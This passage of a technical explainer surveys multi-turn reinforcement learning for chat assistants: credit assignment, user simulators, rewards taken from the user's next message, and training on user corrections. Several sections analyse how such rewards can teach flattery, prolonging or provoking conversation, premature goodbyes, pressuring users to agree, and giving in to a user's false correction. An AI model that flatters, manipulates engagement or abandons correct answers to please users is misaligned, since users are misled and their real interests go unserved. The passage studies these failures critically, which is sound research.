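| Live, calibrated simulator | 34.6 | 91.5 |

In mathematics, both kinds of live training worked better than training on recorded histories. In editing, training with the prompted simulator made the model worse. Calibrating the simulator fixed this, but the improvement over recorded histories was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The example conversations used for calibration came from a larger language model playing the user, so the experiment doesn't show that calibration makes the simulator more like real people. The researchers also reran CollabLLM's method and found almost no gain over the untrained model, but they used the variant that trains on a fixed set of pairs, not the one in the table above.

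*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, October 2026) replaces the single verdict with a rating for each turn. The simulated user privately rates every reply from 1 to 5 before writing its next message, and GRPO trains the assistant to maximise the average rating over the conversation. A small Qwen assistant trained this way met 41.4 per cent of the requirements in a set of real user tasks, up from 28.8 per cent before training. Training with the same simulator but with ratings from a separate judge gave about the same result, 41.1 per cent, and took more than twice the computation. The test scored one reply to a fixed conversation, so it shows that the assistant's replies improved but not that its conversations went better.

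### Dividing the credit between replies

Suppose a simulated user rates three replies 2, 5 and 5. The first reply was a question, and the two answers were good because of what the user then explained. In a typical conversation from the same opening the user gives every reply a 3, for a total of 9. Suppose also that a value function has learned to expect 9 points from the opening, 10 once the user has explained what they want, and 5 just before the last reply. These invented figures give the following credit:

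| Method | Question | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation score for all replies | 12 − 9 = 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ratings from that turn onwards | 12 − 9 = 3 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Learned value function | 2 + 10 − 9 = 3 | 5 + 5 − 10 = 0 | 5 − 5 = 0 |

Giving every reply in a conversation the same score is the simplest method, and often the only choice when success can only be judged at the end, as with a program that must pass its tests. A useless reply in a good conversation then gets as much credit as the reply that made the conversation good, but this evens out over many conversations because useless replies turn up in bad ones too. Adding up ratings from the current turn onwards leaves out the earlier ratings. However, if the model asks a question that leads to better answers later, those answers still get credit for the advantage the question created. Using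 a value function gives the question all the credit, because good answers were already expected after it. REFUEL and CollabLLM get a similar result by simulating different replies from the same point in a conversation.

Rating each turn doesn't ensure that each reply gets its own credit. If the program averages the ratings into one reward for the conversation, as Naous and colleagues do, standard GRPO gives every reply the same average.

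The choice between a sum and an average matters when conversations differ in length. If all ratings are positive, every extra turn increases the sum, so the model earns more reward by keeping the user talking. Two replies rated 5 add up to 10, and an unnecessary third reply rated 3 raises the total to 13 but lowers the average from 5 to 4.3. However, an average can discourage questions in short conversations. A question rated 2 and an answer rated 5 average 3.5, which is worse than a direct answer rated 4. The question gives a higher average only if enough good turns follow it. With three answers rated 5, for example, the average is 4.25. Penalizing tokens, as CollabLLM does, is another way to stop a model from dragging out a conversation.

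### Why noise grows with the horizon

Much of what happens later in a conversation is unrelated to the reply being credited. For example, the user's phone may ring, or the model may phrase a later reply badly. A longer horizon adds more of these unrelated events to the return, while the effect of the reply itself may stay the same size.

Suppose one reply raises the return by 0.3 compared with another, and random variation gives each turn's reward a standard deviation of 0.3. If this variation is independent across turns, the return over H turns has a standard deviation of 0.3√H, which is 0.3 for one turn and 0.95 for ten. For the difference between the replies to be twice its standard error, a developer needs 8 conversations with each reply when the horizon is one turn, and 80 when it is ten. If a user's bad mood carries over from turn to turn, the variation no longer cancels out and the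 developer needs even more conversations.

The way credit is divided also affects the variance of the gradient estimate. Under the same assumptions, and with equally large gradients for all replies, the variance for a ten-turn conversation is 10 units if each reply gets only its own reward, 55 if each gets the rewards from its own turn onwards, and 100 if each gets the total. Including rewards from earlier turns therefore nearly doubles the variance.

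Subtracting a well-chosen baseline removes part of the noise. REFUEL, by Gao and colleagues, uses the score of one continuation as the baseline for the other. An unusually friendly user or an easy opening raises both scores, so its effect cancels in the subtraction, but chance events after the two replies still add noise. CollabLLM averages over several simulated futures, which takes more computation, and cuts them off after a few turns, which ignores later effects. A value function predicts part of the future instead of sampling it. Its estimates vary less, but they give systematically wrong credit if the prediction is wrong.

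Another approach is to add more detailed feedback. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained agents with GRPO on task rewards plus an extra signal drawn from the simulated user's private thoughts and next message. A coach model turns these into short notes on what the user needed. A copy of the agent that has read the notes then scores the agent's original reply token by token, so the training signal covers each part of the reply as well as the outcome. With all nine simulated users in the evaluation, the coached agents did better than agents trained on the task reward alone.

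### Clarifying questions and fewer wasted turns

CollabLLM's training changed when the model asks questions, even on tasks it was not trained on. Wu and colleagues took the version trained on coding and gave it ambiguous and unambiguous questions about short texts. It asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16 per cent before training and 15 per cent for GPT-4o. It also asked for unnecessary clarification more often, answering 72 per cent of the unambiguous questions directly, down from 90 per cent before training.

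Planning and recovery from mistakes are harder to measure, but Wang and colleagues examined 29 mathematics problems that their trained model solved and the untrained one did not. The trained model avoided repeated failed attempts and needed up to 67 per cent fewer turns. Because these problems were selected for the trained model's success, they illustrate how a longer horizon can help but don't show how often it does.

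In the user study, 201 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of three assistants: untrained Llama, Llama prompted to ask questions, or CollabLLM. They talked to the assistant for at least eight turns and rated it along the way. Satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher with CollabLLM than with untrained Llama. Participants using CollabLLM finished in 10.4 per cent less time than those using untrained Llama, and 15.6 per cent less than those using the prompted version, which tended to repeat its questions. Ratings of untrained Llama fell later in the conversation, while CollabLLM's rose. One participant complained that untrained Llama "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Participants also had complaints about CollabLLM, including that it asked for information they had already given.

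Suh and colleagues tested their assistants with 283 people. When an assistant was trained on whole conversations with a simulated user that had learned from real users' messages, participants preferred it to the same model before that training 58 per cent of the time. When the simulator only role-played a user, the figure was 51 per cent, which is indistinguishable from no improvement. On a separate benchmark, the better simulator's advantage was largest in creative writing, role play and editing. There was no clear difference in mathematics or coding, where success depends less on finding out what the user wants.

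In both studies, people compared the trained assistants with untrained ones or with others trained on whole conversations, but not with an assistant given equivalent single-turn training. The studies show that people can benefit from multi-turn training as a whole, but the evidence that the longer horizon itself produces the benefit comes mainly from simulated users, as in CollabLLM's comparison of window sizes.

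## Scoring a reply by the user's next message

Crediting a reply for later turns usually means running or simulating the rest of the conversation. A cheaper method looks only at what the user writes next. Let x be the conversation so far, y the reply and u′ the message that the user sends after it. The developer chooses a scoring rule f that turns a message into a number, for instance by looking for thanks or measuring its tone. The next-message reward is the average score of the messages that the reply might provoke:

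$$r(x,y)=\mathbb{E}\,[f(u')]=\sum_{u'}P(u'\mid x,y)\,f(u')$$

Putting this reward into the single-turn gradient gives

$$\nabla J_1=\mathbb{E}\big[\,f(u')\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

The horizon is one turn because a reply gets no credit for the rewards of later replies. But the reply's own reward depends on how the user reacts to it. Training therefore favors replies that tend to elicit high-scoring messages, whether they solve the user's problem or only improve the user's mood.

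### How a horizon of one can favour flattery

In the café example, the man's own immediate scores favoured the frank reply. Now let f be 1 if his next message is cheerful and 0 otherwise. He writes a cheerful message 60 per cent of the time after the frank reply and 90 per cent of the time after the flattering one, so the average rewards are 0.6 and 0.9. If the model flatters him with probability p, the expected reward is 0.6(1 − p) + 0.9p, or 0.6 + 0.3p. The derivative with respect to p is 0.3, so single-turn training makes flattery more common.

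With his immediate scores, the derivative was −0.1 for a horizon of one and +0.2 for a horizon of two. The next-message reward favours flattery more strongly than the two-turn return did, because that return also included his immediate score, which was 0.1 higher for frankness.

With a horizon of one, later consequences also don't affect the flattering reply's score. If the man does the sums three messages later and complains, the complaint lowers the score of the reply just before it, and the flattering reply still scores 0.9.

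The same mechanism can help a model learn to ask questions. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) describes a rule that rewards a question for the amount of new information in the user's answer, up to a cap. A useful question therefore gets a reward immediately, even though the advice it makes possible comes later. The method also adds an estimate of the question's later value, which the immediate reward doesn't measure.

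### Early experiments with users' reactions

Only the reply that the user received has a next message, so developers often train a reward model on recorded conversations to predict the score of a new reply. The next message supplies the label but isn't part of the input. If the reward model is accurate, its output estimates r(x, y), including any influence the reply has on the user.

Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, trained directly on users' recorded reactions. They put more than 40 small dialogue models online and kept 45,179 pairs of user messages and replies. From 30 candidate rewards, they chose those that were higher for upvoted replies. Some were based on the user's words, such as positive sentiment and laughter, and others on the bot's, such as asking questions. They left out conversation length because it was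 no higher for upvoted replies.

Their program learned offline, meaning from this fixed batch without holding new conversations. It used Q-learning, which estimates an action's value as its reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The horizon was therefore longer than one turn, although each reward came from the latest exchange.

Eighty people then chatted with the bots and rated them. The version that drew the most positive reactions scored 0.25 standard deviations above average on that measure, while the dialogue model it started from scored 0.04 below. One trained bot answered a greeting by wishing the user a great day, and the user called this "very sweet". But the top-scoring version's total rating for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy was 11.3, compared with 16.0 for the starting model. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the small dataset led the bots to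 repeat a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards, so the data may explain the low ratings as much as the choice of reward does.

*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) compared scoring rules on the same 3.1 million replies from Meta's BlenderBot chatbot and the messages users sent back. For each rule, the researchers trained a classifier to predict whether the user's next message would count as good. The chatbot then wrote 20 candidate replies each time, and the classifier picked one. This pushes the replies in the same direction as reinforcement learning would, but without changing the chatbot's parameters.

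The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which crowdworkers preferred the new reply minus the percentage in which they preferred the original chatbot's reply. GPT-3.5 judged whether replies were controversial or unfriendly.

| The next message counts as good if | Lead (points) | Controversial replies (%) | Unfriendly replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot, no rule | – | 17.0 | 9.0 |
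| It exists at all | −1.0 | 24.5 | 12.5 |
| It has at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0 | 12.5 |
| It has at least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0 | 9.5 |
| It has 5 words and isn't negative | +8.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 |
| It has 5 words and is positive | +6.5 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| It has 5 words and is joyful | +9.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 |

Selecting for any reply at all made the chatbot more controversial and no better liked. Pang and colleagues suggest that it may have been provoking users into replying again. The 20-word rule had the largest lead but also produced more unfriendly replies, and a long message can be an angry one. Rules based on tone reduced both problems.

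The percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests 200 replies per rule. If so, the halving of controversial replies under the joy rule is unlikely to be chance, but the rise in unfriendly replies from 9 to 12.5 per cent could be. None of the measures covered flattery. The closest was insincerity, which was 22.5 per cent under the joy rule and 20 per cent originally, too small a difference to mean much.

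Pang and colleagues also tried labels based on the rest of the conversation, counting all the words or messages the user went on to write. They couldn't train a classifier that predicted these labels well enough to use.

Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, tested similar signals on its live users. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) labelled a reply as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages. With K = 1, the user only had to send one more message, and with K = 2, the user had to send two. They also tried labelling a reply as good unless the user pressed the button for another version. They trained a small GPT-2 model to predict the labels and used it to choose the best of four candidate replies from a chatbot with 6 billion parameters.

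In a 30-day trial, choosing replies that kept the conversation going made conversations 23.6 per cent longer than with no selection, and raised the share of users active on day 30 by 12.1 per cent. Choosing replies that users were unlikely to retry made conversations only 3.6 per cent longer but raised the share of active users by 24.7 per cent. Choosing replies with a model that predicted both events raised that share by 30.3 per cent. The margins of error on the increases in active users are about 4.5 points.

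Long conversations were thus a poor guide even to whether people would come back, which was what the company wanted. The trial didn't measure whether coming back was good for them. Whether a user sends another message depends on more than the words of the reply. When the researchers added a one-second delay, conversations became 3 per cent shorter.

### What reinforcement learning does with these signals

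Choosing among a few sampled replies limits how much a flawed signal can distort a chatbot's behavior. Reinforcement learning can distort it more, because each round of training builds on the tricks that scored well in the previous round.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which covers the development of engaging chatbots in production, describes models that predict whether a user will continue the conversation and whether they will click a thumbs-up. Their evaluations of new chatbot versions agreed well with those of an ordinary reward model, but the developers judged them unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning. Users often skipped the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and clicked it after the final answer, so the thumbs-up predictor scored long answers above clarifying questions. Thumbs-ups also clustered at the end of conversations, when users were saying thanks and good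 night, and this led to flattery. The developers used the predictions only as extra scores for ranking sampled replies.

The same clustering helps explain the sign-offs that Meta's model learned from Love reactions, which people tended to give at the end of a conversation. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72 per cent in the original model to 2 per cent with moderate optimisation for Love and 2.8 per cent with aggressive optimisation. In one example from Han and colleagues, the user typed "ok" and the model said goodbye. As with scoring by the user's next message, a model rewarded for clicks on a single reply can learn to produce the situation in which people react warmly.

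The predictors in *CharacterFlywheel* also relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed before the reply. A cheerful user will probably write another cheerful message whatever the chatbot says. When a program compares several replies to one prompt, a score that depends only on the earlier conversation is the same for all of them and cancels out. Such a predictor can look accurate on recorded data but provide little training signal.

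### WildReward

More recently, researchers have tried to interpret the next message more carefully. For *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a large public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. The model classified 82 per cent as expressing no clear feedback, 17 per cent as negative and only 1 per cent as positive. Users complain when something is wrong and otherwise go on to their next request.

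The full method sorts messages into five levels: explicit rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. Positive engagement covers follow-up questions about the answer, which the researchers take as a sign of interest. A reply that leaves out half the answer may also prompt such a question. If the evidence is weak, the classifier has to choose neutral.

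Peng and colleagues then repaired the labels in two ways. They changed a neutral label to a positive one if the message closely resembled another within two turns that had clearly positive feedback. This added about 12,310 positive examples, although they tested the idea behind it on only 20 cases, 18 of which supported it. They also fixed 572 labels in cases where a user had complained about a correct refusal. After discarding the remaining neutral messages, they had about 186,000 examples.

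The reward model learns from the four remaining levels, numbered 1 to 4. It doesn't treat the steps between them as equal. It estimates the probability that the label lies above each boundary, and adds these up:

$$R(x,y)=1+P(\text{label}>1)+P(\text{label}>2)+P(\text{label}>3)$$

If the three probabilities for a reply are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, its score is 2.5. This score is the expected level of the user's feedback, so it is a next-message reward as defined above, with f giving the level.

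Results on established tests of reward models were mixed but respectable for a model trained without paid comparisons. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether style or length skews a reward model's choices, the version with 8 billion parameters picked the better reply 69.7 per cent of the time, against 62.8 per cent for the best conventional model in the comparison. On RewardBench, the same version scored 86.0, well below the top model's 95.1. Drawing the same number of training examples from ten times as many users produced better reward models, so the variety of people seems to matter as well as the number of messages.

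The 572 repaired refusals were only about 0.3 per cent of the labels, but they determined whether the reward model's scores matched the reactions of users who were angry at being refused. The 4-billion-parameter version preferred a refusal to a harmful answer 90.4 per cent of the time with the repairs and 28.5 per cent without them. On harmless requests, which the model should answer, leaving the repairs out raised the score from 72.0 to 97.0 per cent.

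Peng and colleagues also used the reward model to train Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. For each of 20,000 prompts, the current model wrote eight replies, and DPO trained it to prefer the highest-scoring reply to the lowest-scoring one. Its average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 with a conventional reward model. The largest gains were on the two benchmarks that the researchers used for creative writing, Alpaca Eval 2.0 (from 33.1 to 41.3) and Arena Hard (from 55.7 to 63.5). Predicted reactions can evidently improve a model on mathematics and instruction-following as well as on creative writing. But the benchmarks don't test for flattery or manipulation, and no users talked to the trained model.

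### Adding reactions to a final outcome

In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (August 2026), Zhao, Wen and colleagues used the user's next message to supplement a check on whether the task had succeeded. They trained customer-service agents that talk to a simulated user and operate software tools, for instance to change a booking. Everything the agent does between two user messages counts as one reply. When the simulated user answers, it also writes a label for what it is doing, which the agent never sees. The reply scores +1 if the user confirms an action, supplies requested information or ends the conversation satisfied. It scores −1 if the user asks for an explanation, challenges a proposal or changes the goal, and 0 if the answer is vague or malformed.

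The program runs eight conversations from the same starting point and compares reactions at the same place in each. If six of the eight users react to the second reply with +1 and two with −1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.87. The replies with good reactions get a credit of 0.58 and the others −1.73. The program halves this and adds it to the credit for the outcome, which it calculates in the same way from whether each conversation left the company's records in the right state:

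$$A_{\text{reply}}=A_{\text{outcome}}+0.5\,A_{\text{reaction}}$$

The outcome credit goes to every reply in the conversation, while the reaction credit goes only to the reply just before the reaction. Zhao and colleagues call the combination feedback-aware credit assignment (FACA). They compared it with training on the outcome credit alone, using the same simulated user and starting model for both. They didn't test giving earlier replies credit for later reactions, so the experiment doesn't show whether that would work better.

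The next table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three training runs. The averages for Telecom and for the remaining domains are calculated from the published results.

| Model size | Credit | All nine domains | Two Telecom domains | Other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Outcome only | 34.7 | 30.3 | 35.9 |
| 8 billion | Outcome and reactions | 40.6 | 47.4 | 38.6 |
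| 14 billion | Outcome only | 42.5 | 38.5 | 43.7 |
| 14 billion | Outcome and reactions | 52.7 | 83.2 | 44.0 |

With the larger model, almost all of the improvement comes from Telecom, where the agent guides the user through repairing a phone. The user changes a setting and reports what happened, so the next message often contains the direct result of the agent's advice. In a retail task, the agent may make its mistake inside a database that the user can't see, so the user's reaction carries little information about it. Zhao and colleagues offer this explanation, which fits the results, but they didn't test it separately.

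The controls show that the content of the reactions mattered. In a single run with the smaller model, correctly matched reactions gave an average of 39.4 per cent, compared with 34.7 for outcomes alone. Moving each reaction to a neighbouring reply gave 33.9, and assigning good and bad reactions at random gave 32.7. Reversing the signs, so that the agent earned credit for being challenged and misunderstood, lowered the average to 15.1.

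In a repeat of the training, the share of positive reactions rose from 70 per cent in the first 40 steps to 83 per cent in the last 40, mainly because users confirmed more often and gave vague replies less often. Task completion also improved, so better service can explain at least part of the rise. With reactions as the only reward, the same rise could equally have come from an agent that had learned to get people to say yes.

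### Messages that can mean two things

A fourth method, from *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026), simply looks for keywords in the next message. Words such as "incorrect" and "redo" count for −1, and words such as "thanks" and "continue" count for up to +1. The score updates a profile of the user, which determines which stored preferences the assistant sees next time. The language model itself doesn't change, so a misread message harms only that user's profile.

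The four methods treat ambiguous reactions differently:

| What the user does | Irvine and colleagues (continuation label) | Peng and colleagues | Hao and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes nothing more | Bad | No label | No score | Good if the simulated user closes the conversation satisfied |
| Changes the subject | Good | Neutral, discarded | Weaker score | Bad if the goal changes |
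| Gives thanks for a wrong answer | Good if the user stays | Highest level | Good | Good, but the failed task counts against it |
| Gets angry at a right answer | Good if the user stays | Low level, except after a correct refusal | Bad | Bad, but the completed task counts in its favour |

Silence is the hardest response to interpret, because users leave both when they have what they need and when they give up. Treating every departure as a failure trains a chatbot to keep users talking after they have what they need. Discarding these cases avoids that, but it also removes the evidence from users who gave up.

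A user who changes the subject may have been satisfied with the answer or may have given up on getting one. Hao and colleagues therefore measure how similar the user's two messages are and shrink the score when the similarity is low. They also reduce an update when something else was probably at fault. If the user complains even though the assistant had retrieved a relevant preference, they assign only 20 per cent of the blame to the retrieval. Without this correction, the profiles drifted badly.

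Some misreadings do little harm. If a classifier scores satisfied users +1 and dissatisfied ones −1, but mislabels a random 20 per cent of each group, every expected score shrinks to 60 per cent of its true size. This slows training, but the reply users like better still has the higher expected score.

Errors that depend on the reply are worse. If the café owner thanks the model for a wrong but encouraging profit forecast 80 per cent of the time, and for a correct, gloomy one 60 per cent of the time, the wrong forecast has the higher expected score, 0.6 against 0.2. The classifier has identified his gratitude correctly, so a more careful reading of his messages wouldn't change the ranking, and only information from outside the conversation could correct it.

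The outcome check in FACA provides such information, but only some of the time. Suppose four conversations in a group of eight succeed, so the outcome credit is +1 or −1, and the reaction figures are the same as before. A reply that earned thanks in a failed conversation gets −1 + 0.29 = −0.71, so training discourages it. A correct refusal that the user challenged in a successful conversation gets 1 − 0.87 = 0.13, so training still encourages it slightly. But when all eight conversations fail, the outcome credit is zero for all of them, and the total depends only on the reactions. This happened in 28 per cent of groups with the smaller model and 20 per cent with the larger, and in those groups training favoured the failures that users liked best.

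## Learning corrections from the user's next message

A user's next message can contain a correction as well as a judgment of the reply. If a user asks whether a train ticket is refundable, gets three paragraphs and answers "YES or NO only", a score of −1 records that the reply failed but not that the user wanted a one-word answer. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to use this information too. Their horizon is still one turn, but the content of the message also affects which words the model becomes more or less likely to produce.

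### Rereading a reply with the follow-up in view

If a user corrected an answer with "YES or NO only", most chat models would then reply "Yes". This improvement lasts only for that conversation because the model's parameters don't change. Self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), which its developers applied to user conversations in March 2026, uses the model as its own teacher to make the improvement permanent.

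The model has written a reply y to the conversation x, and the user has answered with u′. The program shows the same model the conversation again with u′ added, and calculates how probable each token of the old reply is now. The credit for token i is the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities:

$$A_i=\ln\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,u',y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

Here y<sub>&lt;i</sub> stands for the tokens before it. The training program then follows the usual policy gradient, but with a separate weight for each token instead of one reward for the whole reply:

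$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i A_i\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\Big]$$

Suppose the reply about the ticket began "Generally yes, because". With invented probabilities, the credits might be:

| Token | Probability without the follow-up | Probability with "YES or NO only" | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally | 0.40 | 0.02 | −3.0 |
| yes | 0.70 | 0.90 | +0.25 |
| because | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.3 |

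Training makes the hedge and the explanation less likely and the answer itself slightly more likely. No judge has scored anything.

In a real example, a user asked for an email to a teammate and then for a more formal version. Informal words in the email, such as "Hey" and "Just", got large negative credits. When the user's next message was instead "What is 27\*4?", all the credits were close to zero. Irrelevant messages therefore mostly have little effect, although the developers illustrated this with only 24 interactions, and a change of subject sometimes gave weak positive credit.

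*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) compares what such a teacher learns from different kinds of help on reasoning problems, using critiques of other problems as a placebo. A written critique changed the teacher's scores specifically at the errors, while the correct solution did not. A complaint that identifies the fault may therefore be more useful for this kind of training than a correct solution.

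### Training on 14,000 real conversations

SDPO's developers trained several models on about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a selection of WildChat conversations that contain signs of feedback. As a check, they repeated the training on a random WildChat sample of the same size. The table gives the scores for Qwen3-8B.

| Benchmark | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
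|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard v2, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Training on the selected conversations raised the smaller Qwen3-4B's scores by 8.2 points on AlpacaEval and 1.3 on IFEval, but lowered its score on maths and coding by 1.2. The developers suspect that smaller models interpret follow-up messages less reliably.

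The improvement can't have come from copying the replies in the data, some of which older models wrote, because training Qwen3-4B to imitate them cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, Qwen3-8B scored about 36.5 per cent before and after SDPO. This is mildly reassuring, but the test doesn't include users who push back.

The developers also tested personalisation with simulated users. With a user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat its untrained version in over 85 per cent of comparisons after 50 interactions. When the user's preference reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. The judge was told to ignore factual correctness, so the experiment shows how quickly a model can learn a style but not whether its answers stay accurate.

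### Does the update maximise what the user wants?

The developers give an idealised argument that SDPO maximises a hidden reward, meaning how much the user really values the reply. It rests on two assumptions. First, the user favours messages that bring a higher reward r(x, y, u′):

$$P(u'\mid x,y)=\frac{P(u'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y,u')}}{Z(x,y)}$$

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Second, the model treats the message as evidence about the reply and updates by Bayes' rule, so that π(y | x, u′) is proportional to π(y | x) P(u′ | x, y). The average credit for a whole reply is then

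$$r(x,y)-\ln Z(x,y)$$

where r(x, y) is the average reward over the messages the user might send.

The developers describe this as the hidden reward up to a normalisation term, but that term also depends on the reply. If one reply makes every possible next message one point more rewarding than another reply does, r and ln Z both rise by one, and the credit stays the same. Maximising the credit is the same as maximising the reward only if Z is equal for all replies.

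The second assumption also fits complaints badly. People complain about length mostly after long replies, so by Bayes' rule, conditioning on the complaint should make a long reply *more* probable. SDPO can learn from the complaint because the model treats it as an instruction. The benchmark results support the method better than this derivation does.

### OpenClaw-RL: a vote and a hint

In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) extract the verdict and the correction separately. They built their system around OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's computer.

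A judge model reads the reply and the user's next message, then scores the reply +1, 0 or −1. It is instructed to give +1 if the user says thanks or simply moves on, −1 if the user asks to redo, rephrase or change something, and 0 if the message is ambiguous. If the judge finds a useful correction in the message, it also writes a hint of one to three sentences, such as "Answer only yes or no". The program adds the hint to the original prompt, and the model that wrote the reply, now given the hint, becomes the teacher.

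The training loss adds the two signals with equal weight:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{vote}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{hint}}$$

The first part is the GRPO loss, which normally compares several replies to one prompt. A live user sees only one reply, so the vote itself becomes the credit for every token in it. The second part looks at the four tokens that the model considered most likely at each position. The credit for a candidate token v is

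$$A_v=w_v\;\mathrm{clip}\big(\ln\pi(v\mid x,h)-\ln\pi(v\mid x),\,-1,\,1\big)$$

where h is the hint and w<sub>v</sub> is the token's share of the probability among the four. (Both probabilities also take the earlier tokens of the reply into account.) Clipping keeps the difference between −1 and 1, so that a few extreme tokens can't dominate the update. The judge writes up to three hints, and the program picks the one whose teacher agrees most with the model about which tokens are likely.

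All the personalisation results come from simulated users. A Qwen model played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, each using OpenClaw for work on maths homework. The student disliked bold text and numbered lists, the teaching assistant wanted comments of at least 100 tokens, and the teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!". Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions it took for the model's first reply to meet the user's preference three times in a row.

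| Training signal | One model for all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Vote and hint | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Vote only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hint only | 29.7 | 29.4 |

The combination learned fastest. But with a separate model for each user, it only matched two memory systems that store information about the user without retraining the model. Both systems needed 15.1 sessions. The preferences were also easy to satisfy superficially. One comment for the teacher was "Correct answer: 189 hours." before training and several lines of praise, including "Brilliant work!", afterwards.

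### Rewriting the reply

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, by researchers at Meta and Johns Hopkins, describes a third approach, reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), which uses the follow-up to produce a better reply. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat. About 27 per cent retried the same request and included some feedback, while only 1 per cent were praise. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83 per cent were retries with feedback.

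For each of these messages, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters revises the reply that prompted it. DPO then trains the model to prefer the rewrite, y<sup>+</sup>, to the original, y<sup>−</sup>, by increasing

$$\ln\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x,p)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x,p)}$$

Here p is the description of the user's long-term preferences, and π<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen copy of the starting model. In the ticket example, the model learns to prefer "Yes" to "Generally yes, because". (A second version of RLHI needs no follow-up. It ranks sampled replies with a reward model that has access to p.)

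A language-model judge playing the user compared each model's replies with ChatGPT's original ones. The untrained model won 32.5 per cent of the comparisons and the model trained on rewrites won 52.0 per cent. But a model trained on fresh replies, written without the old reply or the user's feedback, won 46.3 per cent, so about 70 per cent of the improvement didn't depend on what the user had said. In a small study with ten people, the model trained on rewrites won 72.6 per cent of comparisons with the untrained one.

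The quality filters made a much larger difference. A reward model scores each rewrite against the original, and the program discards rewrites that score lower. Other filters remove poor prompts. With filtering, training raised the results by 23.4 points on the user-based test and 17.7 on standard benchmarks, compared with 2.5 and 3.3 without it. The researchers explain that real feedback can be harmful or contradict the user's earlier requests. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* also reports mixed results from training on replies improved using real users' complaints.

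### A user who is wrong

None of these three papers tests what happens when a user's correction is wrong, such as when the model says the capital of Australia is Canberra and the user replies, "No, it's Sydney." The closest test is a mathematics experiment with RLHI, in which simulated users said which step of a solution was wrong. Training on the corrected solutions raised the average score on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8. But the complaints came from human annotations of real errors, so the simulated users were always right. The analysis that follows is therefore based on how the methods work, and its probabilities are invented.

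With SDPO, the result depends on how much the user's claim changes the model's predictions. Suppose "Canberra" is a single token with a probability of 0.90. If the model still gives it 0.85 after seeing the user's message, the credit is ln(0.85/0.90), or −0.06, and almost nothing changes. If the probability falls to 0.30, the credit is −1.1, and training makes "Canberra" less likely even in conversations where the user never mentioned Sydney.

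OpenClaw-RL penalises the correct answer, "Canberra", in both cases. The judge will probably vote −1, because its instructions treat a correction as a sign of failure and its prompt doesn't include the user's question. The hint might be "The capital is Sydney". If the model sticks with "Canberra" despite the hint, the hint adds only about −0.05 to the credit for "Canberra", for a total of −1.05. If the model switches to "Sydney", the hint adds −0.9, for a total of −1.9. The judge could recognise the mistake from the reply alone, but its instructions don't include checking facts.

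In RLHI, if the model accepts a user's false claim that Sydney is Australia's capital, it writes the error into the new reply, and DPO would train it to prefer that reply. The filter can remove this pair, because a reward model that detects the error should score the rewrite lower. With an obscure fact, the reward model may miss the error and score the more polished reply higher. The rewriting prompt includes an instruction to follow safety and ethical guidelines even if the user suggests otherwise, but it has no similar instruction about facts.

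| Method | The model stands firm | The model gives in |
|---|---|---|
| SDPO | Almost no change | The correct answer becomes less likely |
| OpenClaw-RL | The vote makes the correct answer less likely | The vote and the hint both make it less likely |
| RLHI rewrites | The rewrite keeps the correct answer, so only the wording changes | Training favours the wrong answer unless the filter removes it |

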